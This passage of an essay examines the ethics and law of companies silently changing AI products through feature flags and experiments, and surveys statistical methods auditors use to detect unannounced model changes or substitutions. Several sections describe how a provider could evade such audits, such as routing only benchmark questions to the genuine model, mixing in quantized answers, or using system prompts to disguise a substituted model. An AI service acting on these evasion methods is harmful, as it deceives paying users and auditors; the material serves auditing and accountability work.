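Facebook responded that its users had already consented by accepting its terms. But US rules for research on people require researchers to explain a study's purpose, expected length, risks and benefits. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) concludes that a click on "Agree" under blanket terms clearly falls short of this standard. Most people do not read such terms, but reading them would not have helped, because the policy in force during Facebook's experiment did not contain the word "research".

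People who sign up for an online service know that it will change, and it would be absurd for the provider to ask each of them before moving a menu. Accepting the terms of service can reasonably count as agreement to ordinary changes like this. It is much weaker evidence that users agreed to a change they could not have foreseen and would probably have refused, such as the removal of their friends' happier posts.

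Companies can also reply that advance notice would spoil many experiments, because people who know what a test is about may behave differently. University researchers have the same problem. Their ethics boards can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise, and can require researchers to explain the study to participants afterwards. A company could likewise run a short, low-risk test without notice and tell participants when it ends.

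### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a scholar of bioethics, thinks that much of the hostility to experiments is a mistake. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls it the "A/B illusion": people condemn a test of two practices although they would accept either one if a company imposed it on everyone untested. Her argument is roughly this:

1. A company may adopt A for everyone without asking, and it may do the same with B.
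2. In an A/B test each person gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company could not have given to everyone.
3. A test shows which one works better, while a company that simply picks one is guessing.
4. The test is therefore no worse than adopting either one untested, and it is often better.

The education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software. Two showed students encouraging messages, and the third showed none. Critics condemned the experiment when the press reported it. Yet hardly anyone would have objected if Pearson had added the messages for everyone, which would have been the worse choice because students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

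### What people object to

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested for the illusion. Each participant read about one decision (to adopt A, adopt B or run an experiment comparing them) and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. The average rating was 3.93 for printing it on the doctors' badges and 4.35 for putting it on posters, but only 2.74 for randomly assigning patients to one or the other.

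None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In four studies, the researchers also analysed participants' comments and found that 18% of people who had read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or notified those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of people who had read about a policy. Education and scientific knowledge made almost no difference, and healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

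In seven scenarios outside hospitals, these percentages of participants rated each decision inappropriate:

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A and B added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
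| Poverty relief | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

In every scenario, more people objected to the experiment than to either policy, although the difference was not statistically significant for basic income.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, participants judged either a change in a company's policy or an experiment testing such changes. When people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than they rejected the policy alone. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer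 who wants staff to exercise. People would accept a test of a €5 reward for going to the gym but dislike a test of a fine for staying away, only because they dislike the fine itself.

The same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, questioned Meyer's statistics in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). They imagine a host who gives each guest, at random, a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% of guests but the lottery is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them objects to lotteries in general.

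The figures in the table fit this explanation. In six of the seven scenarios, the experiment drew fewer objectors than the two policies added together, and for poverty relief the numbers are almost equal. The sum is an upper limit, though, because some people may object to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap from new data and calculated an average rating of 3.44 for whichever policy each person liked less. The experiments had averaged 3.48, so the ratings showed no aversion to experiments beyond dislike of the policies. They did not reanalyse the hospital scenario but thought it flawed, because only people who read about the experiment learned that the director had two potentially life-saving measures and was withholding one from each patient.

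Meyer's team responded with a study in which each of 1,955 participants rated both policies and the experiment comparing them (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*). In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example cannot explain. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options, compared with 44% who ranked it as the worst.

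Later work has not settled the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, 2023) reports seven further studies. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the researchers found the aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six studies with different wording, questions and participants. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the team had changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which mattered, and that the aversion had still appeared on some measures.

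Some people seem to dislike experiments as such, at least in some settings, but the dislike does not seem to be general. Neither side disputes that people object to an experiment if it includes something they would reject anyway. A company therefore cannot dismiss complaints about a higher price or a deliberately weakened answer as confusion about experiments.

### Testing in secret

Meyer's argument for testing does not justify secrecy, since a company can announce a test. Simonsohn thinks people don't mind harmless experiments, but still advises companies to tell their users about them. Meyer and colleagues worry that public hostility will lead decision-makers to run trials in secret.

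The first premise is also more plausible when people can see what the company is doing. If a company imposes a bad change on everyone, users notice, compare notes and complain. Anthropic, for example, restored Claude Code to its public pricing page within hours of removing it. Customers in a secret test on 2% of users get the same version as they would under a universal change, but they have hardly anyone to compare notes with and lose the protection of many people complaining together.

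People who accept unannounced changes but object to unannounced tests can become consistent by accepting both, as Meyer would like, or by objecting to both. Meyer and colleagues concede that it is often reasonable to want a say before someone imposes an untested policy. For most software, users could ask for notice of both tests and changes, which would be a much lighter demand than a right to approve them.

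### Reliance and update opacity

A user who has no wish to approve a change may still need to know about it. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases in which expert users cannot say why a model now gives a different output for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain why this matters. Through repeated use, people learn what to expect from an AI system, when to trust it and how to interpret its warnings, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. An argument for disclosure follows:

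1. To use a fallible tool well, people need to know where it tends to fail, and they learn this largely from experience.
2. A change to the tool can make what they have learned false.
3. If nobody mentions the change, they have no reason to start checking differently.
4. The company knows about the change and can mention it at little cost.
5. The company therefore owes users notice of changes that could affect when they should trust the tool.

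Suppose a lawyer uses an AI model to summarise 100 leases a month. After a year, she has found that each month it gets the payment terms wrong in about ten leases and the termination terms wrong in one. She therefore checks every payment summary against the lease and trusts the rest, so she catches about ten errors a month and misses one.

The provider then switches her to a new version, which makes two payment errors and five termination errors per hundred leases. The total has fallen from eleven to seven, and the provider's tests show an improvement. But the lawyer still checks only the payment terms, so she catches two errors and misses five. Her clients now get five times as many uncorrected mistakes as before. Since she is finding fewer errors, she may start to trust the model more.

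Ferrario and Hatherley describe a similar hypothetical problem in medicine. A hospital uses an AI system to help decide whether stroke patients should be treated on site, transferred to a specialist centre or kept under observation. The supplier retrains it after an upgrade to the hospital's scanners. Its overall performance improves slightly, but its advice changes for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who does not know this keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can show that the system met its standards, and the hospital that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change, so it is unclear who is responsible.

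A lawyer who had to read all 100 leases in full would gain little from the summaries, and a general warning that AI models make mistakes doesn't help her work out where to look. Both points weaken the reply a company might give, that professionals should check everything, especially since AI providers warn them about mistakes.

A better reply is that a duty to announce every change would overwhelm people, since Meta alone changes thousands of settings a day. Ferrario and Hatherley agree that too many trivial notices would do harm. They also reject halting updates, because a model that never changes gradually becomes less suited to its work. They want companies to disclose a change once it is large enough to affect how people should rely on the system. In their example, doctors would see a brief message that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 might differ from before, and auditors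 would get a detailed record.

The risk of overloading users is a good argument against a duty to notify everyone of every change, but a much weaker one against a duty to publish a full list of changes, which would burden only those who chose to read it. Such a list would probably not have helped a busy doctor, though.

Providers also do not know how each customer checks the output. The maker of the lease tool might see its update as an improvement that needed no warning. A notice would help the lawyer only if it listed the kinds of answers that had changed, including those that had improved, because her checking habits depended on the old pattern of errors.

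Feature flags also make it harder for people to learn about software from one another. Suppose the lawyer asks a colleague whether the termination summaries are reliable. If he still has the old version, he will honestly say yes, but his answer will be wrong for hers. Product reviews and published test results can mislead readers in the same way if they cover a different version from the one the reader has.

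### Equal treatment

The two lawyers in this example may also be paying the same price for different products. Researchers who run trials of cash payments to poor households face a similar complaint. According to *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation*, the central objection to random assignment is that it treats equal people unequally. It is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some of those who got nothing thought this was unfair.

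Applied to software, the argument is as follows:

1. Customers who pay the same price for a product of the same name have equal claims on the company.
2. A company should treat equal claims equally unless it has a good reason that it could give to the people who do worse.
3. A flag can give some of these customers a worse version.
4. The company then owes them such a reason.

Whether it has one depends largely on how it chose the groups.

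A company can defend assigning users at random by saying that it did not know which version was better and that everyone had the same chance of getting either. This defense holds only until the results are clear, because the company can then give everyone the better version. A cash trial is different because the researchers already know that money helps but do not have enough for everyone.

The uncertainty also has to be about what is good for the user. Instacart knew that a higher price was worse for the shopper and was unsure only how it would affect sales. Random assignment made its tests impartial, but it did not give shoppers who paid more a reason to accept them.

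**Choice by status.** Employees who get a new version first also get its faults first. They usually know they have it, and the company pays them for the time they lose, so customers have little to complain about during the trial. If employees keep a better version afterward, the company needs another justification. It can fairly say that it sells a particular product and never promised customers the best one it could make. That answer is less convincing if the staff version fixes a serious fault that the company knows customers still have. These customers have a stronger claim to a warning than to equal treatment, because a warning would let them protect themselves even without the fix.

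Few people object when a company sells a better version at a higher price, because customers can see both offers and choose. Customers have no such choice if the company secretly gives its best service to those it most fears losing. Suppose it raises its model's reasoning effort for large clients whose contracts are about to expire and leaves everyone else on a lower setting at the same price. It could hardly explain this to the others, and the scheme works only if they don't find out that they are getting less because the company is less worried about losing them.

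Customers' commercial value can also determine which of them bear the risk of a bad test. A company may exempt its largest clients from experiments because angering one would be expensive. That leaves more of the risk to individual subscribers, who are less likely to have the staff or records to detect a fault.

Customers are rarely paid for taking part in a random test, but they may still benefit over time. A person who uses a service for years will be in the worse group of some tests and the better group of others, and will gain from what the company learned from other users. This is a reasonable defence of tests that aim to improve the product. It hardly applies to someone who leaves after a month, and it fails if the company keeps the whole gain, as it might in a test of higher prices. A company that tests prices could at least refund the difference afterwards, because it knows what everyone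 paid. It is harder to compensate people who were given worse answers, because a month's free subscription would not repair, for example, a mistake in a lease.

### Silence, misleading impressions and false statements

A company can leave users ignorant in three ways, which differ in how much justification they need.

A company can say nothing about a feature flag. GitHub does this when it tries an unfinished feature on its employees, and most people would see nothing wrong with it, because customers have no false belief about the feature and do not depend on it. Silence is wrong only if the company had a duty to speak, for instance because it changed something users were relying on.

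A company can also create a misleading impression without saying anything false. The visible notices on Claude Fable 5 did this by giving users reason to assume that an answer without a notice was unrestricted. A company that misleads people this way cannot defend itself by saying it had no duty to inform them, because it helped cause their mistake. A company that announces some of its limits should therefore also say whether there are others.

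Finally, a company can make a false statement, as Uber did when it showed officials cars that did not exist. Dietvorst and colleagues describe OkCupid's experiment as lying to customers about how well they matched a potential date, and they think the lie angered people more than the experiment itself. Participants in *Critical Condition* accepted some experiments that involved deception, so people evidently do not regard every deception as equally serious. But a user who asks a question and receives a false answer has done all that anyone could expect of her, and is worse informed than if the company had refused to reply.

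Whether silence about a change misleads users depends on what they have reason to expect. If a provider openly describes a model name as an alias, users should expect the model behind it to change. But if it sells a snapshot as one fixed version and then alters the model, the name becomes misleading.

A company that does not disclose a change can also end up making false statements about it by accident. Suppose a customer asks whether her version has changed, and a support agent who does not know about the experiment assures her that it has not. The agent is not lying, but the company has told the customer something false when it has accurate records of the change. It could prevent this by letting support staff look up a customer's flags.

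### What makes non-disclosure harder to defend

None of these arguments requires a company to announce every flag. Together they suggest six features that make silence harder to justify:

| Feature | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | A different button colour | Clearly worse answers or a higher price |
| Duration | A test that lasts a few days | A limit with no end date |
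| Stakes | Film recommendations | Medical or legal work |
| Payment | A free trial | A subscription bought for the very ability that the company has reduced |
| Intent to conceal | The company did not think the change worth mentioning | The company designed the change so that users would not notice |
| Way out | A setting that restores the old version | No choice except to leave the service |

The number of people affected matters for the total harm, but a customer whose work suffers is owed just as much when few others are in her position. Anthropic's estimate that its hidden limits on Fable 5 would affect very little traffic was therefore a weak defence to offer the customers they did affect.

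Users have a stronger complaint if they have paid, but they can have one without paying. Facebook's users, for example, paid nothing but still objected to what the company had done to them.

Intent to conceal is evidence of what the company believed, whereas the other features measure harm. If a company hides a change because it expects users to object, it can hardly claim that they would have agreed. A company may have a better reason for secrecy, such as an investigation of misuse or a short test that notice would spoil, but then it can usually tell people afterwards.

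An opt-out is of little use to people who don't know that their software has changed. Claude Code customers who saw the message about lower reasoning effort could raise the effort again, but those affected by the later reasoning bug received no message and had no setting to correct it.

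## How outsiders detect changes that were not announced

Outsiders cannot see a company's list of flags, so they have to examine the program on their own machines and the answers it gives. Anyone can read the program's files, but the files show only part of what the company can change. The answers reflect every change, but they also vary by chance, so outsiders need statistics to interpret them.

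### Reading the program and its traffic

Companies often shorten the names in their code before they release a program, but text that the program needs while it runs, such as flag names, web addresses and prompts, tends to stay readable. Users can search the installed files for this text, which is how a customer found Anthropic's plan-mode test. They can also compare two releases to see when an instruction first appeared.

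Outsiders can record what the program sends and receives. A request to an AI provider normally contains the conversation, the model's name, any system prompt that the program adds locally, and sometimes settings such as reasoning effort. If the program sends "medium" from one account and "high" from another with the same settings, the recordings reveal the difference without any statistical analysis. The reply sometimes names the model that answered. One user's log, for example, showed GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex.

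This evidence doesn't show what happens on the company's servers. There, the provider can add another system prompt, run a classifier or adjust the model, and still return the same model name. Nearly everything of interest in a website chatbot happens on the server, so an outsider has to judge from its answers.

### Repeating a benchmark

The simplest way to test the answers for changes is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known solutions, and run it again later. This works well for large changes, but detecting small ones takes surprisingly many tasks.

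Suppose a coding assistant completes 80% of tasks, and an unannounced change lowers this to 77%, about the size of the drop that Anthropic measured from its word limits. An auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (80% power). For each version she needs roughly this many tasks:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.80 − 0.77)²
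  = 7.84 × 0.3371 / 0.0009
  ≈ 2,900
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. The last part is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. A fall from 80% to 60% would need only about 80 tasks per version. With 100 tasks per version, the auditor would detect the three-point fall about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. She needs fewer tasks if she gives both versions the same tasks and they tend to fail on the same ones.

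Some changes are too small for benchmarks to detect reliably. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether benchmarks would expose a provider that cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing it less precisely. On a test of general knowledge, a large Llama model from Meta scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in an 8-bit version. Detecting that gap would require about 250,000 questions per version, but the test has only 14,042. On a hard science test, the 8-bit version scored higher.

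A dishonest provider can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can also blame a low score on the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, if it does not disclose that setting.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

A benchmark scores each answer only as right or wrong. Other tests compare the wording of answers. These tests work best for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the service's.

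In model equality testing, an auditor puts the same questions many times to a provider's service and to a genuine copy of the model, then measures whether answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that a third of the Llama services audited by the test's inventors deviated from the genuine model. But Cai and colleagues found that a provider could defeat the test by using an 8-bit version of the model for only some answers. When 20% of the answers came from that version, the test flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. They also trained text classifiers to tell full-precision answers from quantized ones, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

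Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a method that needs only one answer to each question from the service. The questions come from real users' conversations, so the provider has little chance of spotting the audit. It works like this:

1. Send 100 prompts to the service, once each.
2. Run each prompt 100 times on the genuine model.
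3. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the genuine model. The model ranks all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by likelihood, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. Find where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If its score is higher than 93 of theirs, it gets the value 0.93.
5. Check whether the 100 values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

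If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers. If a cheaper copy tends to choose less expected words, its values crowd towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

```
ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) )²
```

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value. The fraction inside the brackets is where that value would fall if the values were evenly spaced. With 100 prompts, the 50th value should be near 0.495. If it is 0.70, it adds about 0.04 to the sum. The auditor concludes that the models differ if chance alone would produce a sum this large less than 5% of the time.

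Zhu and colleagues measured how often a test for substituted models detected the substitute, averaged over every share of requests that a provider might divert to it. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, when false alarms alone would give about 5%. The test was much better at detecting hidden prompts that switch off a model's safety training, averaging 86% to 90%.

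The audit uses only 100 short answers from the service, but the auditor must generate 10,000 on her own hardware. She must also match the service's settings and have a copy of the genuine model, so she cannot use this method on closed models such as Claude. The researchers did not test the method against a provider that knew how it worked.

### Watching the model's probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Outsiders can use these to detect changes that leave the answer the same. For example, a model might answer "Hello" both before and after an update, although the probability of "Hello" has fallen from 61% to 41%.

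Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this to monitor services cheaply. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat the request several times in each of two periods. They then average the logarithm for each token in each period and calculate

```
S = (1/m) × Σ | a(i) − b(i) |
```

where m is the number of different tokens, and a(i) and b(i) are the two averages for token i. If three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −2.5 last week and have −0.9, −1.0 and −2.5 now, S is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or 0.2.

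The logarithms fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider processes requests in varying batches and on different chips. To check whether 0.2 is unusual, the auditor pools the samples from both periods, splits them at random many times and recalculates S for each split. If random splits rarely produce a value of 0.2 or more, she concludes that something has changed.

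The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
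| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could reliably detect a single step of further training on one example, or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. This sensitivity is also a drawback, since a detected change may make no practical difference to users.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in 19 services from OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The 37 cases are therefore unconfirmed, although the researchers set a high threshold for counting them.

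Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. A provider can also withdraw them or make them more expensive to collect. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ended one-token checks there. These checks can also miss a change that affects only the later part of an answer, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner.

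### Tests from 2026 that need only text

Newer methods don't need log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in a model's answer. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word, but on these "border inputs" the first word varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of them more likely than the other.

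To find border inputs, which are prompts that get more than one answer from the same model, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. She samples these 50 times to establish the normal pattern. To check for a change later, she takes three new samples from each of five prompts. One prompt would not be enough, because a prompt with two equally likely answers will produce the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time.

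Hourly checks for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices, and the method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial services. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that, in one of these cases, the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Because the company had disclosed this change, it was not a silent update as Abraham and Bucknall define the term. An auditor who detects a change must therefore also check what the provider has published.

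Other new tests check companies that resell access to AI models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. Each model picks some answers more often than others, and this pattern differs from one model to another. With five such questions and 250 requests, costing less than five cents in total, the test usually detected a complete swap between any two of 16 models. However, a different system prompt or setting could also trigger the alarm when the model was the same.

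Most of these tests share this weakness because they detect a difference in behaviour but not its cause. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends 800 short requests at each check. In trials on models they hosted themselves, it detected most changes at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same criticism of several recent tests, in which an honest provider's change of set-up looks like a substituted model.

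Deliberate evasion is harder to detect. A reseller might start a conversation with the genuine model and later switch to a cheaper one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model can take on another's identity from the text already in the conversation, which helps hide the switch. One test in the paper still detected 81% of such switches between closed models, but it requires access to the official service for comparison.

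A provider could settle such doubts by running the model in a sealed part of the processor that produces a signed record of the software and model it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this slowed their server's token output by less than 3% under heavy use. Outsiders cannot impose this check, so it helps only when providers agree to it.

### From an API to the users of an app

Nearly all these methods test an API, because a program can send it thousands of identical requests and control the settings. But most people use an app, where the provider adds its own prompts, classifiers and routing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the APIs. The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. When the researchers repeated a question,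 one answer was right and the other wrong in about 5% of pairs from the apps, compared with 3% from the APIs. Adding system prompts that people had extracted from the apps did not close the accuracy gap.

An earlier study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences in how ChatGPT treated a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o in the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API version, which OpenAI's documentation had described as a way to evaluate the chatbot. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. An auditor who monitors only the API could therefore raise an alarm about a change that app users never experienced, or miss one that they did.

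Most published tests look for change over time by comparing a service with its own past or with a reference copy, usually through a single account. If a company turns a flag on for 2% of app users and leaves it on for months, an auditor whose account is in the other 98% won't see the change.

To find such a flag, she needs many accounts. If the company chooses accounts at random, each one has a 98% chance of being unaffected. The chance that all n accounts are unaffected is 0.98 to the power n, and she wants this to be 5% or less:

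```
0.98^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.98) ≈ 148.3
```

If a change affects a random 2% of users, an outsider needs 149 accounts for a 95% chance of holding at least one that is affected. Wang and colleagues compared three accounts per provider and found no significant differences in accuracy. This is useful evidence against large differences that affect many users, but three accounts would include an affected one only about 6% of the time if the change reached a random 2%.

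An auditor who has an affected account still has to test every account to find out which one it is. If the flag lowers the task success rate from 80% to 77%, she needs about 1,400 tasks per account, or more than 200,000 in total, even if she combines all the other accounts as a baseline. At 5% significance, about seven unaffected accounts would also look different by chance, so she would have to retest every account that did. The Instacart researchers had an easier job because they were comparing prices, which are exact numbers.

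The calculation also assumes that the company picks accounts at random from all users. Anthropic's subscription test covered only new customers, so an auditor with 149 old accounts would have found nothing. A company might also choose by country, or give everyone in an organisation the same version. Volunteers with ordinary accounts cover more of these cases than accounts an auditor creates, but they are harder to coordinate. Some providers' terms also restrict automated use or benchmarking.

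### Complaints from users

Users outnumber auditors and test software on their own work, so they may find a fault that no benchmark covers. But chance also has a large effect on what they report. A developer who gives an assistant ten tasks a day, each with an 80% chance of success, will see five or more failures on about 3% of days. Among 100,000 such developers, roughly 3,300 will see that many failures on any given day, even if nothing has changed. These developers are more likely than the rest to post about their results, and readers see their posts together.

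Users may also think software has changed when it hasn't. Someone who has just read that a model is getting worse may check its work more closely and blame the company for mistakes she would have overlooked a week earlier. People also give a tool harder tasks as they come to trust it, which lowers its success rate.

A lack of clear complaints is weak evidence too. According to a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. A complaint is more useful if the user has kept the original task, the date and the version number, because someone else can then try to reproduce the fault. Saved logs, such as those used in the independent analysis of Claude Code sessions, are better still because they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood, though they cannot rule out that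 the work became harder.

### Asking the model

Many users ask the chatbot whether the company has changed it. A chatbot has no memory of its earlier versions and cannot inspect the servers it runs on, so it can answer only from its training, the conversation and any instructions from the provider.

Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models about their identity and technical details such as size or quantization. The models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about technical details were correct. They often refused to answer or made up a figure. When the researchers used the system prompt to tell three models that they were Llama, from Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. A provider could use a similar prompt to hide that it had substituted one model for another.

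A model's statement that it has been changed is no more reliable than a denial, since the model may just be agreeing with the user. To learn anything from it, the user would have to put the same question to a version she knew was unaltered, and that version might well give the same answer.

The model's answer can be informative if the provider has given the model the facts. Even then, the user is relying on the provider's word, as with ChatGPT's promised answers about which model is active.

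## What law and platform rules require

Users often cannot prove that a company has changed their software, so it matters whether the company has a legal duty to tell them. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring companies to disclose feature flags. Consumer protection, research and AI laws cover some flags, depending on what the company promised, who the user is and how much the change affects them.

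To compare these laws, suppose a company sells an AI chatbot for $20 a month and has a million subscribers in the US and the EU. To save computing power, it turns on a flag that shortens answers for a random 5% of subscribers for six weeks. These 50,000 people pay the usual price, and the company doesn't tell them about the flag. Its terms of service allow it to change the service at any time.

### Deception by omission

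Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency that enforces it, the FTC (1983), explained in a policy statement that it treats a practice as deceptive under three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

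The agency doesn't have to prove that the practice injured anyone, according to a legal outline from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers.

The FTC wrote that "not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." An omission is misleading when people need the missing information to avoid a false belief created by the company's claims or by their own reasonable expectations. If the chatbot company advertised detailed answers and then shortened them without saying so, the omission probably makes the advertising misleading. If it advertised only access to a chatbot, the FTC might need evidence of what subscribers expected. The sentence in the terms of service would not necessarily protect the company, because the FTC does not assume that fine print corrects a misleading impression.

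The flag would also have to be material. The FTC is likely to consider information material if it concerns a product's performance or quality. A limit that removes warnings or steps in an explanation would probably qualify, but one that removes only greetings and repetition probably would not. The FTC also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew or should have known that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. An internal memo predicting that subscribers would cancel if they knew about the flag would therefore help show materiality. So would a more expensive plan with longer answers, since the FTC accepts a price difference as evidence that a feature matters to buyers.

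The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who misleads such customers soon loses them. A chatbot subscription is fairly cheap and renews every month, but subscribers cannot easily evaluate it.

In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T over a similar limit, accusing it of slowing mobile data for customers on "unlimited" plans once they had used a certain amount in a month, in some cases by up to 90%. The FTC alleged that AT&T had done this to at least 3.5 million customers without adequately telling them. AT&T replied that it had announced the policy, that it affected only about 3% of customers, and that they received a text message first. It settled in 2019 for $60 million and agreed to state such limits prominently in future. The settlement left the legal question undecided, and a case against the chatbot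 company would be harder, because "unlimited" is a much clearer promise than most AI companies make about the length of an answer.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. According to PolicyRisk, a reference website, an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC also accused AT&T of unfairness.

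Secrecy helps the FTC with the second part of the test, because subscribers can't avoid a limit they don't know about. The first part, that the harm is substantial, is harder to show. Six weeks of the chatbot cost about $28. If shorter answers made the service worth a tenth less, each affected subscriber would lose about $2.80, and all 50,000 together about $138,000. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but did not give a minimum. The company could argue that the saved computing power made the service faster for everyone else, so the FTC would have to weigh one group's loss against the other's gain.

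Subscribers cannot sue under the FTC Act, although many states have consumer laws that let them bring similar claims. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC had long used to win refunds in court allows only orders to stop a practice. Such an order would achieve little against a flag that the company had already turned off after six weeks. The FTC has other ways to get money back, but they are slower.

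### Why research rules rarely apply

The Common Rule, the US government's main set of rules on human-subjects research, covers studies that a federal agency conducts or funds. It usually does not apply when a company experiments on its customers with its own money, and it did not apply to Facebook's emotional contagion study.

The Common Rule's definition of research also excludes many A/B tests. It covers only systematic investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company testing whether shorter answers reduce its costs is mainly making a business decision. If it planned to publish a paper on how people respond to short answers, the test would look more like research, but the company would usually still not need approval unless it had federal money or a university partner.

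Maryland is an exception because state law extends the federal requirements to all research on human subjects, whoever pays for it. Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that this law covered Facebook and OkCupid. A company could still reply that an ordinary product test does not meet the federal definition of research.

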